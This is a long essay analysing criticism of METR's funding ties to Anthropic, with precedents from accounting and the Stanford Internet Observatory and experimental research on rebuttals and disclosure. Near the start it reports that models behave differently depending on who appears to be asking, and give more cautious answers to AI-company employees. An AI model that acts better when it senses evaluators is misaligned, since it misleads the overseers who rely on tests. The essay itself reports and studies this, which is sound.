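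The article also raises a technical problem that would affect impartial and biased evaluators alike. In August, the evaluator Transluce reported that leading models behave differently on the same task depending on who appears to be talking to them. The differences were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to employees of AI companies. An evaluator who works inside a company through an employee's account might therefore see better behaviour than the public does. Chiodo wanted to sample a model's behaviour when it has no indication that anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that this would not help anyone anticipate new problems.

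Krywko also showed that writers can discuss independence without discussing donors. Chiodo worried that evaluators who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both object to embedding evaluators in the company, so their complaint would also apply to an evaluator with no prior connection to Anthropic.

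Outside checks stayed in the news after September. In October, CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that California and dozens of countries wanted compulsory AI audits, while lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls. When METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) led with METR's finding, not METR's funders. The headline calls METR a "group", which suggests the editors did not expect most readers to have heard of it. If so, the September attacks are unlikely to have made METR central to the national argument about AI, whatever their effect on people who follow AI policy.

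### Critics who share evidence but not aims

METR's critics used many of the same facts for different purposes. Some oppose new rules for AI. The Foundation for Freedom Online warned that the people who define "safe" AI stand to gain influence over what AI systems say and who can use them. It thought proposals for embedded evaluators and government controls could help determine which systems companies may release. According to ABC News, the investor David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump called talk of risks to humanity a hoax.

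Others, including Gyges, want the state to do the inspecting. The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small and little-known federal agency, could do some of this work. It already evaluates some companies' models, according to ABC News, although the companies take part voluntarily.

A third group, which includes Booz Allen's head of AI, would keep private evaluators but choose different ones. In November, Desai (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *Schellman CEO* about what she considered a giant loophole in the White House accord on AI, and asked who audits the AI auditors. Her firm, Schellman, sells the kind of accredited assurance she was discussing, so companies that accepted her argument might hire it. Fortune disclosed this direct conflict of interest at the top of the article. As with METR, the conflict is a reason to check her argument carefully but not to ignore it.

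Shifting the debate to METR helps these groups to different degrees. American companies generally do not have to admit evaluators, so opponents of regulation get what they want if the argument about METR goes on indefinitely and no law passes. Gyges gains nothing from an endless argument, because bringing about government inspection requires persuading people that METR is inadequate and then persuading them to give someone else stronger powers. Commercial evaluators need companies or the law to create demand for their services, so they also lose if the public concludes that nobody can evaluate AI impartially.

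### The case for discussing the checker

There is a good argument that shifting the topic from outside checks to the checker can improve the debate. If independence is part of what makes outside checks worth having, as Bak-Coleman argued, then questions about METR's funding belong in that debate. A law that required companies to hire evaluators but ignored who chose and paid them might even do harm by giving the public false confidence.

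An AI Frontiers essay makes this argument about the bills in Congress and the states. The leading proposals would have the government license private organisations and set the outcomes they must certify. But AI developers would typically choose and pay the organisation that certified them, which gives it a reason to be lenient. The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, which would put the insurer's money at stake. This works only if the insurer has to pay for the harm, which is doubtful for a catastrophe that costs more than the insurer's capital.

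It is also better to have this argument now, because legislators can change who pays evaluators fairly easily while they are drafting a law. Once an industry of certifiers exists, it will lobby to protect the arrangement that funds it. In the Gujarat trial, auditors became more truthful after researchers took away the plants' power to choose and pay them, which suggests that who chooses and pays the auditors can determine whether outside checks work at all.

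But the argument supports some discussions of the checker more than others. The clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposed is a general rule about funding and accreditation, which would still be useful if METR closed, as would Gyges's proposal for auditors with enforceable powers. Bass's call for Congress to investigate one network would leave the next evaluator with the same incentives. Discussing METR's ties improves the wider debate when it leads to rules that cover every evaluator, but a discussion that ends with a verdict on METR mostly displaces that debate.

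Bak-Coleman's two posts are a small example of criticism becoming more useful. After he published the first, people involved in the AI Evaluator Forum sent him AEF-1. Five days later, he published the second, about the gaps in AEF-1. Their reply therefore led to more criticism of evaluators, as the dilemma's second premise predicts. But the second post identified clauses that the Forum could rewrite, whereas the first had described a web of connections that no single evaluator could undo. This is limited evidence, because it is only one exchange and he might have found AEF-1 by himself.

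Outside checks can also fail for reasons unrelated to the checker's independence. In 2021, New York City passed a law requiring employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check them for bias and to publish the results. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites it as a law whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) looked for the results at 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers had a lot of discretion to decide that the law did not cover them. Debating only the auditors' independence would overlook this problem, because even a perfectly independent auditor makes no difference to an employer that never hires one.

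### What polls have asked

Surveys in the US and UK show public support for outside checks on AI. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American technology policy group, surveyed 3,128 American adults in spring 2025. Seventy-two per cent favoured having independent experts test the safety of AI systems, far more than favoured testing by the government or the companies themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, surveyed 3,513 UK residents for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), and 88 per cent thought it important that the government or regulators have the power to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm.

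The two surveys measured support for different things. The British respondents endorsed a legal power to withdraw products, which METR does not have and has never claimed. The Americans endorsed testing by "independent experts", which few people would oppose, but METR's critics dispute that METR is independent. The 72 per cent is therefore good evidence that Americans want someone other than the company to do the testing, but poor evidence that they would trust any existing evaluator.

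Neither survey measured how support changes when people learn an evaluator's name or who funds it. A pollster could test this by randomly splitting respondents into two groups. One group would answer a question about testing by independent experts. The other would first read that some donors to a leading evaluator own shares in the companies it tests. Both groups would then say whether they trusted the evaluator and whether the law should require outside testing. If the information reduced trust in the evaluator but not support for the law, people would be judging the two separately. If it reduced both, doubts about one evaluator would be weakening support for outside testing in general.

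Such an experiment would need roughly 1,300 people in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in support from 72 to 67 per cent. Gallup's sample was large enough for that. The experiment would still miss part of what METR fears, because legislators and journalists could stop discussing compulsory testing while most people still supported it.

### The accountants' fight over independence

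American accounting firms had a similar dispute in 2000. That January, the SEC released an inquiry that found more than 8,000 breaches of independence rules at PricewaterhouseCoopers, one of the five firms that audited most large American companies. Most involved staff who owned investments in companies the firm audited. But Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, was more worried about consulting. Auditors were earning large fees for advising the companies whose accounts they checked, and an auditor who upset the managers could lose both kinds of work. In June, Levitt proposed banning much of this consulting.

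Three of the five firms and the accountants' professional body fought the proposal. They argued that nobody had proved that consulting had corrupted an audit, that consulting helped auditors understand their clients, and that no firm would risk its reputation for one client's fees. Kenneth Lay, the chairman of Enron, wrote to Levitt to defend his company's arrangement with Arthur Andersen. Levitt later said that members of Congress had threatened the SEC's budget. In November 2000, he settled for a compromise that let auditors keep most of their consulting but required companies to disclose what they paid for it.

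*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman, 2006) explains this history partly through what it calls strategic issue cycling. The public pays attention to subjects like auditing only now and then, usually after a scandal, but accounting firms always have money at stake. The firms can therefore resist or delay reform while attention is high, and recover lost ground once it fades. The paper also argues that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If that is right, many of the accountants who denied any bias in 2000 were sincere, but their sincerity was little evidence that they were unbiased.

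The firms' victory lasted about a year. Enron collapsed in December 2001. Levitt's disclosure rule had made its auditor's fees public, and they made the conflict easy to explain. In June 2002, a jury convicted the auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice for destroying documents. The firm gave up auditing public companies that summer, and almost nothing of it was left when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. In July 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act with three votes against it in the House and none in the Senate. The Act banned most of the consulting that Levitt had tried to ban.

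The charge against the accountants was therefore largely justified, and their reply succeeded only until a disaster discredited it. The public debate in 2002 was almost entirely about the checkers, yet outside checks were stronger afterward. The other four firms kept their businesses and gained work, because the Act required more auditing. But companies still pay their own auditors, and Moore and colleagues thought the Act left the central conflict in place. In 2011, the new auditing board considered making companies change audit firms every few years. The House voted in 2013 to forbid such a rule, and the board soon dropped the idea. Strategic issue cycling would predict this, since Enron was by then more than a decade in the past.

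### The Stanford Internet Observatory

The second precedent ended much worse for the people under attack. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, founded the Stanford Internet Observatory in 2019 to study the abuse of social media. During the 2020 American election, it worked with the University of Washington and others in the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked false claims about voting and reported some of them to social media companies. Several government bodies could also send reports to the partnership.

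Critics accused the Observatory of helping the government censor Americans. They pointed out that the idea for the partnership had come from Stanford students interning at CISA, the federal agency responsible for election security, and they cited a later grant from the National Science Foundation. The Foundation for Freedom Online was among the earliest and most persistent accusers, and its founder, Mike Benz, claimed that the partnership had classified 22 million tweets as misinformation so that Twitter could censor them. By 2023, a House committee had subpoenaed Stanford, and a conservative legal group had sued the university and the researchers. The Foundation for Freedom Online had already used this method with some success when it compared METR with the "censorship industry".

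The Observatory replied that 22 million was the number of tweets its researchers had counted afterwards, when they studied how the most popular rumours had spread. According to the partnership's own report, it had flagged 4,832 web addresses to the companies, which acted on about 35 per cent of them, mostly by adding labels. The companies made those decisions. This rebuts the use of the 22 million figure, but not the whole complaint. The partnership, while in contact with a government agency, did ask private companies to consider acting against lawful speech, and someone could accept every number in the reply and still object to that.

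Stamos stepped back from leading the Observatory in late 2023. In June 2024, the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford had not renewed the contract of the research director, Renée DiResta, and that other staff were looking for new jobs. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the Observatory, and said that the founding grants were running out and that work on child safety would continue, but the election research ended. Less than two weeks after Platformer's report, the Supreme Court threw out a related case against the government because the plaintiffs had not shown standing to sue, and noted that some of the lower court's factual findings appeared to be clearly wrong. DiResta has since argued that institutions should respond quickly to campaigns like the one against the Observatory instead of waiting for them to pass.

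Outside scrutiny of social media also weakened in the United States. Twitter ended free access to its data for researchers in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers had used to track what spread on Facebook. In 2025, the National Science Foundation cancelled many grants for research on misinformation. The attacks on Stanford did not cause all of this. Elon Musk had bought Twitter and wanted to charge for its data, and Donald Trump had won an election after promising to end what he called censorship. The University of Washington, which faced many of the same accusations, kept studying election rumours in 2024. The European Union's Digital Services Act, meanwhile, gave approved researchers a legal right to data from the largest platforms and required those platforms to pay for annual independent audits.

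The law explains part of the difference between the two precedents. American companies had to be audited throughout the fight over auditors' independence, so when Arthur Andersen failed, its clients had to find another auditor. American law did not require social media companies to cooperate with Stanford or anyone else, so when the Observatory gave up its election work, they had no duty to replace it. AI evaluators in the United States are in roughly the Observatory's position. If METR lost the public's trust, Anthropic and OpenAI would have promises to keep but, in most cases, no legal obligation to invite another evaluator.

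The two cases differed in more than the law. Levitt attacked the accountants because he wanted better audits, whereas the Observatory's main opponents wanted its work to stop. Enron also gave the public a dramatic example of a failed audit, and nobody produced a comparable example against Stanford. With only two cases, we cannot tell how much each difference mattered. METR's critics include both people who want better evaluations and people who want its work to stop.

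## Whether a rebuttal repairs the damage

The Stanford Internet Observatory corrected a false figure about its work and still lost its election research. We cannot tell from this whether the correction helped, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Psychologists can make that comparison by randomly assigning some people to read only an accusation and others to read a reply as well. Their experiments concern scientists, politicians and hamburger chains, so how far each one applies to METR depends on how closely it resembles METR's situation.

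### How much an accusation hurts

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, measured how different attacks on a scientist change people's attitudes to the scientist's findings. They gave 439 American college students, and then 199 adults from 39 states, invented or obscure scientific claims, so that few would already have an opinion, and followed some of the claims with a sentence of criticism. In one example, a scientist claimed that a chemical in a foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers. Some participants also read that he had been a paid consultant to the powder's maker for over eight years. Others read that his study had no control group, or that investigators had caught him fabricating data.

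Participants rated each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). The table shows how far each criticism moved the average rating against the claim.

| Criticism | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Flaw in the research | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
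| Reputation for sloppiness | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Degree from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The conflict of interest did about as much damage as fraud or a serious flaw in the research. The differences among the four damaging criticisms were not statistically significant in either experiment, and the two attacks on competence had no clear effect. Barnes and colleagues had expected the conflict of interest to matter less than a flaw in the evidence. They suggest that people care more about a scientist's integrity than ability. If the same is true of evaluators, criticism of METR's donors is more damaging than criticism of its small staff. But the experiments may exaggerate the difference, because they presented the scientist's sloppiness as other researchers' opinion and the consultancy as fact.

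The consultant's tie to the company was also much closer than METR's tie to Anthropic through its donors. Participants knew almost nothing else about the scientist, and they gave their ratings immediately. Someone who has followed METR's work for years would probably react less strongly to one sentence about its funding.

Outside the laboratory, an attack can plausibly win sympathy for its target among people who dislike the attacker. Undark's *The Uncertain Resiliency of Public Trust in Science* (2025) describes a study which found that, during Donald Trump's first term, 12 per cent of American adults became more sceptical of scientific expertise in response to his dismissal of science, while 20 per cent became more trusting. The study was not an experiment, and the pandemic began during the same period, so it is hard to be sure what caused the changes.

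### Innuendo and denial

Some of the charges against METR were only suspicions, such as the one Gyges raised about the RAND grant. In 1981, Daniel Wegner and colleagues studied how much damage such suspicions can do by showing students newspaper headlines about people they had never heard of. Some headlines made an accusation, such as that Bob Talbert was linked with the Mafia. Others asked whether he was, denied that he was, or reported something harmless. The question hurt Talbert's image almost as much as the accusation. The denial did less harm, but it still left a worse impression than the harmless headline.

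The source of innuendo may not matter much. Jean-Noël Kapferer, who studies rumours, writes that innuendo was less persuasive than direct accusation in this research but still had an effect even when its source had low credibility.

The denial headline gives some support to the view that METR should have stayed silent. But the headline gave no evidence, and readers had not previously heard of any connection between Talbert and the Mafia, so they could reasonably wonder why a newspaper had bothered to deny it. People who had already read Bass's post knew of the accusation before they saw METR's reply.

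More recent research also suggests that hints can mislead people. *Innuendo and pointing suspicion in news coverage can fuel conspiracy theories* (2018) reports an experiment by Benjamin Lyons, Vittorio Merola and Jason Reifler with about 1,000 participants, in which implication alone increased belief in false claims. Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation* describes a study in which people found it harder to give up a false conclusion when a news story had implied it than when the story had stated it. This may be because they had worked out the implied conclusion for themselves. A critic who lists connections and lets readers draw the conclusion may therefore be harder to answer than Bass, who stated outright that METR was on Anthropic's payroll.

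People who repeat a critic's charge can also leave out the caveats. According to the Kellogg School of Management, David Dubois, Derek Rucker and Zakary Tormala asked a chain of people to pass on a message that a restaurant was using worm meat in its burgers. People passed on the rumour but often left out their doubts about it. They could likewise leave out Gyges's admission that there was no proof, or the qualifications in METR's answers.

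The worm-meat story comes from a real rumour about McDonald's. Tybout, Calder and Sternthal (1981) compared three responses to it in *Using information processing theory to design marketing strategies*. Participants heard the rumour from someone working with the researchers. Some then heard a refutation like the one McDonald's had used. Others heard about a fine French restaurant that served worms, to give worms a more pleasant association. A third group answered questions about their own visits to McDonald's, to make them think about something else. The refutation was ineffective, but the other two responses made people rate McDonald's more favourably.

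This is weak evidence against refuting a charge about funding. Thinking about worms can make a burger less appetising even to people who know the rumour is false, but a false claim about METR's payroll should matter much less to someone who has stopped believing it. The two successful strategies would also be a poor way to answer a fair question, since neither helps people judge whether the charge is true.

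### Answering the content or the technique

The best evidence that leaving an attack unanswered does harm comes from Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch, who published six experiments with 1,773 participants in 2019. In their main scenario, participants read about a fictitious disease and a recommended vaccine against it, then followed a public discussion in which someone argued against vaccination. An advocate for science either left the argument unanswered or replied in one of several ways. A topic rebuttal gave the facts about the vaccine, while a technique rebuttal exposed the trick in the opponent's reasoning. *A call for immediate action to increase COVID-19 vaccination uptake* illustrates the difference with the demand that vaccines be 100 per cent safe. A topic rebuttal would describe how safe vaccines are, and a technique rebuttal would point out that no medical product could meet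 that standard.

Leaving the argument unanswered did the most harm to people's attitudes to vaccination and their intention to get vaccinated. Both kinds of rebuttal reduced the damage but didn't always remove it. Schmid and Betsch found no evidence that using both worked better than using one, or that rebuttals backfired.

These experiments measured support for the vaccine rather than trust in the advocate. They are therefore relevant to support for outside checks, because an advocate who answers bad arguments against testing AI models may keep people in favour of testing. They are weaker evidence about METR's reputation, because METR has to defend itself, and readers have good reason to be more suspicious of that than of an advocate defending vaccines.

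A technique rebuttal also requires a mistake in the critic's reasoning. METR could fairly object if a critic treated both its warnings and its reassurances as proof of corruption, but dismissing Gyges's questions about free tokens as a rhetorical trick would be unfair.

*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* reports three more experiments with the same scenario. The researchers did not recruit committed deniers because they thought deniers were unlikely to change their minds, so the results are about people who are still open to persuasion. These findings could help an evaluator persuade an undecided legislator, but probably not the Foundation for Freedom Online.

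The style of a reply seems to matter less than whether there is one. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* gives its main result in the title. Little and Sulik (2025), in *How do you argue with a science denial meme?*, compared answers to a popular argument against evolution that asks why there are still monkeys. American participants rated literal explanations as clearer and more persuasive than witty analogies, whether or not they accepted evolution. However, people can rate an argument as persuasive without changing their beliefs. *Effects of a Video of Science Rejection by a Social Media Influencer* (2025) cites a rule of thumb from crisis communication research that any response to criticism is better than none, but finds only limited evidence about how to word replies to false claims about science on social media.

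### Do corrections backfire?

Many managers worry that denying a false story will make people believe it more. Nibat, Trendel and colleagues (2026), in *Familiarity backfire effects?*, asked 301 managers about this. Sixty-nine per cent had heard that corrections might backfire, and their average concern was 67 on a scale from 0 to 100.

Nyhan and Reifler (2010) popularized the idea that corrections can backfire, reporting several cases in which a correction strengthened a false belief among the people it was meant to persuade. In the most famous case, conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had. But Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that reliably had this effect. In 2021, Nyhan himself wrote that backfire effects were extremely rare.

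Corrections might also backfire because they usually repeat the claim, and people tend to find a claim more believable if they have seen it before. Briony Swire-Thompson, Joseph DeGutis and David Lazer reviewed the evidence in 2020 and argued that poor measurement could explain many apparent backfires. If researchers measure a belief with one unreliable question, some people's answers will move in the wrong direction by chance. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023), Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson repeated a 2017 experiment with a reported backfire effect but could not reproduce the effect.

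Nibat and colleagues compared the effects of repetition and correction in five studies with 4,337 participants. They used false stories that had actually circulated about companies, including one that workers at the Corona brewery urinated in the beer. In the first study, participants rated the stories' accuracy from 1 to 4. Seeing a story a second time raised its average rating by 0.15 points. Labeling it "false" according to outside fact-checkers lowered the rating by 0.59 points, while labeling it "disputed" lowered it by 0.18, roughly cancelling the effect of repetition. Repetition did not significantly outweigh correction in any of the five studies.

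METR's denial probably resembles the weaker label, because readers who see METR contradict its critics may conclude only that the matter is disputed. If an independent accountant checked METR's records and found no payments from Anthropic, that finding could justify the stronger label for the payroll claim.

The dilemma also depends on the idea that a reply spreads the charge to people who had not heard it. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) tested this in three experiments with 1,718 people. Some participants read only a correction of a false claim they had never encountered. A week later, the researchers compared their beliefs with those of people who had read neither the claim nor the correction. The first experiment showed some sign that the correction had increased belief in the claim, but the second did not, and the combined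 evidence from all three was against such an effect.

Nibat and colleagues also studied new audiences, with 1,400 participants. People who had first seen a false story with a "false" label gave it an average accuracy rating of 1.77 when they saw it again without the label. People who had never seen a label gave repeated false stories an average of 2.31 and new ones 2.10. First seeing a story with a correction seems to have given people some protection against believing it later.

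*Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (2023) mostly found no backfire, but its last experiment found an exception that is especially relevant to METR. That experiment used situations in which readers had reason to distrust the correction. The paper gives the example of a city spokesperson whose denial looks self-serving. Ratings on a scale still showed no backfire, but people's answers in their own words did. METR's denial of its own conflicts of interest is also self-serving, so this may be the best experimental reason for METR to be cautious, although the backfire appeared on only one of two measures in a single experiment.

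In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, people who saw a correction just after reading a false headline believed the headline less a week later, but corrections shown before the headline had no significant effect on belief in it. An evaluator may therefore gain little by rebutting a false accusation before its audience has heard it. This reasoning doesn't apply to disclosing a real conflict in advance, because there is no falsehood to correct.

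### Reputation recovers less easily than belief

People can stop believing an accusation and still think less of the accused. In the second study by Nibat and colleagues, people who had read no news about the brands gave unknown ones an average rating of 4.63 on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings averaged 3.33 among people who had repeatedly seen a false story about such a brand, and 3.60 when the story was labeled "false". The label recovered only 0.27 of the 1.30 points lost, or about a fifth. For well-known brands, it recovered almost nothing.

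These figures probably exaggerate the lasting harm, because participants rated each brand right after reading an unpleasant story about it, while the comparison group only rated a list of names. But Emily Thorson found a similar pattern in 2016. False accusations against a politician continued to affect people's opinion of him even when they accepted an immediate correction, an effect she called a belief echo.

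*Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* (2021) reports a similar pattern in an experiment about a hospital. Among the 216 participants who saw a correction, the original news article had no influence on average, but this average combined people who had read false criticism with people who had read false praise. The criticism still hurt the hospital's image after the correction, and corrected praise apparently hurt it about as much. METR should therefore be careful about letting its supporters exaggerate its independence.

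Greitemeyer and Sagioglou (2015), in *Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher's Credibility?*, found a much fuller recovery. They told some participants that a psychologist had been accused of reporting inconclusive data and that his university's ethics committee had demanded the retraction of an article. In the larger of their two studies, with 358 participants, people rated him on a scale from −5 to +5. Those who read about his article but no accusation gave him 2.35. One group that heard the accusation gave him 0.38, then 2.47 after the researchers told them he was innocent. Another group that heard the accusation and nothing more stayed at 0.27. The smaller study, with 185 participants, also found a large recovery.

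The researchers presented his innocence as an established fact, which METR cannot do by issuing a statement. Greitemeyer and Sagioglou think the exoneration may have worked so well because it was credible, and they acknowledge that the accusation was vague. Participants also gave their second rating only minutes after the first. The smaller study used a real researcher whose article had been retracted over fabricated data, which participants learned at the end. A false exoneration had restored their trust in him, so recovering trust after an accusation is not evidence that the accusation was wrong.

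Other experiments suggest that it matters who makes the correction. In a report on correcting misinformation, Nyhan and Reifler found that corrections persuaded people most when the news outlet and the expert did not seem ideologically aligned with them. *Negating the Effects of Fear Appeals in Election Campaigns* describes an experiment in which a credible accusation cost a candidate votes, and a denial or counterattack from a second credible source helped undo the damage. METR's best witness against the payroll claim may therefore be Gyges, who criticised METR at length but accepted that it refuses cash from AI companies.

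A good reply also gives people another explanation for whatever made them suspicious. Nyhan and Reifler had participants read about a politician who resigned suddenly, with hints that a bribery investigation was the reason. Explaining that he was leaving to run a university was more effective than a denial backed by unusually strong evidence. METR could similarly explain that it needs free tokens to run the models it tests, as long as it did not present this as the reason for all the free tokens it receives.

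### Which parts of the dilemma survive

The dilemma's first premise was that trust in an evaluator falls if it leaves a charge unanswered. The experiments support this for people who hear the charge and have little other information. Accusations did immediate harm, and in Greitemeyer and Sagioglou's studies the harm remained when no exoneration followed. But the researchers made sure that everyone in the relevant groups read the accusation. Most of the public may never hear about METR's donors, in which case silence would do little to lower their trust in METR.

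The second premise was that an answer spreads the charge and keeps attention on the evaluator. An answer informs some people of the charge, but it seldom makes them believe it. It may slightly lower their opinion of the evaluator, as Wegner's denial headlines did for the people they named. None of these experiments tested whether answering prolongs a controversy, because participants only read what the researchers gave them and then left.

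For the same reason, the experiments do not support the third premise, that attention to the evaluator crowds out the question of outside checks. Barnes and colleagues showed that a conflict of interest makes people doubt a scientist's claim about foot powder, but they did not examine whether it also makes people less interested in having scientists test such products.

Both options in the dilemma, replying and staying silent, may still damage trust, but they are unlikely to do equal harm. Suppose 1,000 people have heard a false charge, and each has lost 10 points of trust in the evaluator on a 100-point scale. A reply reaches 600 of them and restores 5 points each, a gain of 3,000. It also reaches 500 people who had not heard the charge, who lose 2 points each, a loss of 1,000. The reply does more good than harm as long as it reaches fewer than 1,500 new people.

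These numbers are invented, but they show what the decision depends on. With these effects, a reply does more good than harm unless the people it introduces to the charge outnumber those who already knew it by more than two and a half to one. A reply on the social network where the accusation appeared would probably do more good than harm, but a national press conference to answer a charge in an obscure newsletter might not.

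### When the charge is partly true

In most of these experiments, the charge was false and the correction was true. METR's case is more complicated. METR can refute the charge that it is on Anthropic's payroll, but it does accept free tokens, and some of its donors have invested in Anthropic. A reply can only explain those two facts or put them in perspective.

A fully successful reply to an entirely false accusation returns trust to its previous level. If the accusation is partly true, people who return to that level have ignored something relevant. Participants in Barnes and colleagues' experiments reasonably became less confident in a scientist who worked for the company. An evaluator should want people to trust it as much as they would if they had read an accurate account of its ties from the beginning.

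An experiment could test for this with three groups. One would read an accurate description of METR's funding, another would read Bass's version, and the last would read Bass's version followed by METR's reply. The reply would succeed if the last group trusted METR about as much as the first. If the last group trusted METR more, the reply would have misled them.

A true but narrow denial could mislead people. METR's statement that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies is accurate, but some readers might conclude that it has no financial connection to Anthropic. In 2017, Todd Rogers and colleagues studied paltering, the deliberate use of true statements to create a false impression. They found that it could help people in negotiations but damaged their reputations when the other side found out. There is no evidence that METR meant to mislead anyone, but a reader who later learned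 about the donors' shares might suspect that it did.

Denial is also riskier if evidence for the charge may appear later. In 2004, Peter Kim and colleagues showed participants a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return in a previous job. When the accusation was of dishonesty, denying it restored trust better than apologising. But if evidence of guilt then emerged, an accountant who had apologised was trusted more than one who had denied it. METR should therefore make only denials that none of its grant agreements would contradict if they became public, even though it may be tempted to deny as much as it can because accusations about funding are mostly about integrity.

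The closest match to METR's problem is an experiment on trust in climate scientists, registered in April 2026. The *Preregistration* (2026) describes a plan to compare 20 messages within one large sample, because there is little evidence on how to strengthen that trust. According to the study's *Questionnaire*, one message responds to the claim that climate scientists are paid to support certain policies. Participants first say how far they agree with the claim. They then read that environmental scientists earn a median of $80,060 a year, and that the scientists chosen to work on the US National Climate Assessment are unpaid volunteers. They also read that the government does fund climate research, but that the amounts are relatively small. METR could answer its critics similarly, by conceding its financial ties and stating their size, but it would first have to publish the value of its free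 tokens and the amounts its donors give.

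## Whether disclosing funders and conflicts restores trust

Publishing those amounts might not increase trust in METR, because some readers would learn for the first time that its donors include investors in Anthropic. The effect depends partly on what is disclosed. An evaluator can list its funders, as METR does on its website. It can describe its safeguards against bias, such as the right to tell readers when a company has redacted something. Or it can admit a specific conflict before critics find it, as METR did with the employee who was discussing a job at Anthropic. Researchers have tested all three approaches, mostly in medicine, food research and mock trials.

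### Listing funders

The best-known experiment, by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012. They sent American doctors summaries of trials of three invented drugs, and 269 doctors replied. The summaries varied in how rigorous the trial was and in the funder they named: a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (the US government's medical research agency) or none. Compared with naming no funder, naming a drug company cut the odds of a higher rating by 37 per cent for the trial's rigour, 29 per cent for confidence in its results and 32 per cent for willingness to prescribe the drug. Compared with naming the government agency, it roughly halved the odds of a higher rating for willingness to prescribe.

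The doctors also paid attention to the trial's methods, but they rated company-funded trials lower by a similar amount whether the methods were strong or weak. Jeffrey Drazen, the journal's editor, objected in the same issue that doctors should judge a trial by its design and data. The Cochrane review makes the doctors' caution easier to defend, because it suggests that bias in a sponsored trial may not show in its methods, though nobody knows whether they lowered their ratings by the right amount.

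Later studies have often found no effect. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* reports a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists who read about a fictitious antipsychotic drug. Disclosing industry funding made no detectable difference to how reliable or relevant they thought the results were. Psychiatrists who met drug company representatives or received company money found the results more credible, while those with more scientific experience found them less so. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, also found no evidence of a large effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions.

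Disclosure made little difference in real decisions either. Leslie John and colleagues (2019) ran a trial at a medical journal in which some peer reviewers saw the authors' conflicts of interest and others did not. Reviewers who saw them rated the papers' quality 2.74 out of 5 on average, and the others rated it 2.70. Susannah Rose and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with about 1,900 patients at the Cleveland Clinic. Patients who received a letter about their doctor's payments from industry knew more about the payments than patients who did not, but trusted their doctor just as much.

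These results seem to contradict the experiments by Barnes and colleagues, in which a consultancy hurt a scientist's claim about as much as fraud did. The tie may have been more noticeable to Barnes's participants, who read one claim followed by one sentence of criticism, than to the peer reviewers, who had a whole paper to assess. If so, a note about funding in a long METR report will hardly affect most readers until a critic opens an essay with it.

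Many people also distrust research organisations before they read any disclosure. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* reports a 2023 survey in which 84 per cent of American adults were at least somewhat confident that scientists provide trustworthy information about their subject. But 70 per cent thought that scientists would not publish a finding that went against the interests of the organisation running the study. A list of respectable donors is unlikely to change the minds of people who already doubt that an organisation would publish bad news.

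### Describing safeguards

An evaluator could answer such doubts by explaining how it limits its funders' influence. Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, tested whether adding more trusted partners could make up for a tie to industry. They asked 642 people to judge a proposed study of the health risks of genetically modified foods or trans fats. The research team included some combination of a university, a government agency, an advocacy group and the food company Kellogg's. When Kellogg's took part, 77 per cent of people said something negative about the partnership, compared with 28 per cent when it did not. Adding the other partners did little to help.

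In 2019, Besley and colleagues tested three safeguards in a study of trans fats: an arm's-length arrangement to protect the university's researchers from the other partners, an independent advisory board, and a promise to publish all the data and analyses. In an experiment with 1,263 people, participants expected the research to be substantially less fair when it had an industry partner, and any one safeguard recovered only a little of the loss. In a second experiment, with 1,076 people, combining the safeguards brought little benefit.

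Kellogg's was part of the research team, so its tie was much closer than that of a METR donor who owns Anthropic shares. Anthropic's programme with Accenture is more like the Kellogg's case. The experiments suggest that the public would still be suspicious of the programme even if Anthropic added an advisory board and a university to it.

But a safeguard can work whether or not it impresses the public, as the new rules for auditors in Gujarat did. Describing safeguards may also help specialists who know what to look for. For example, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about its models, then asked to interview employees who had not seen its answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic agreed, but METR managed only one interview before publishing the review.

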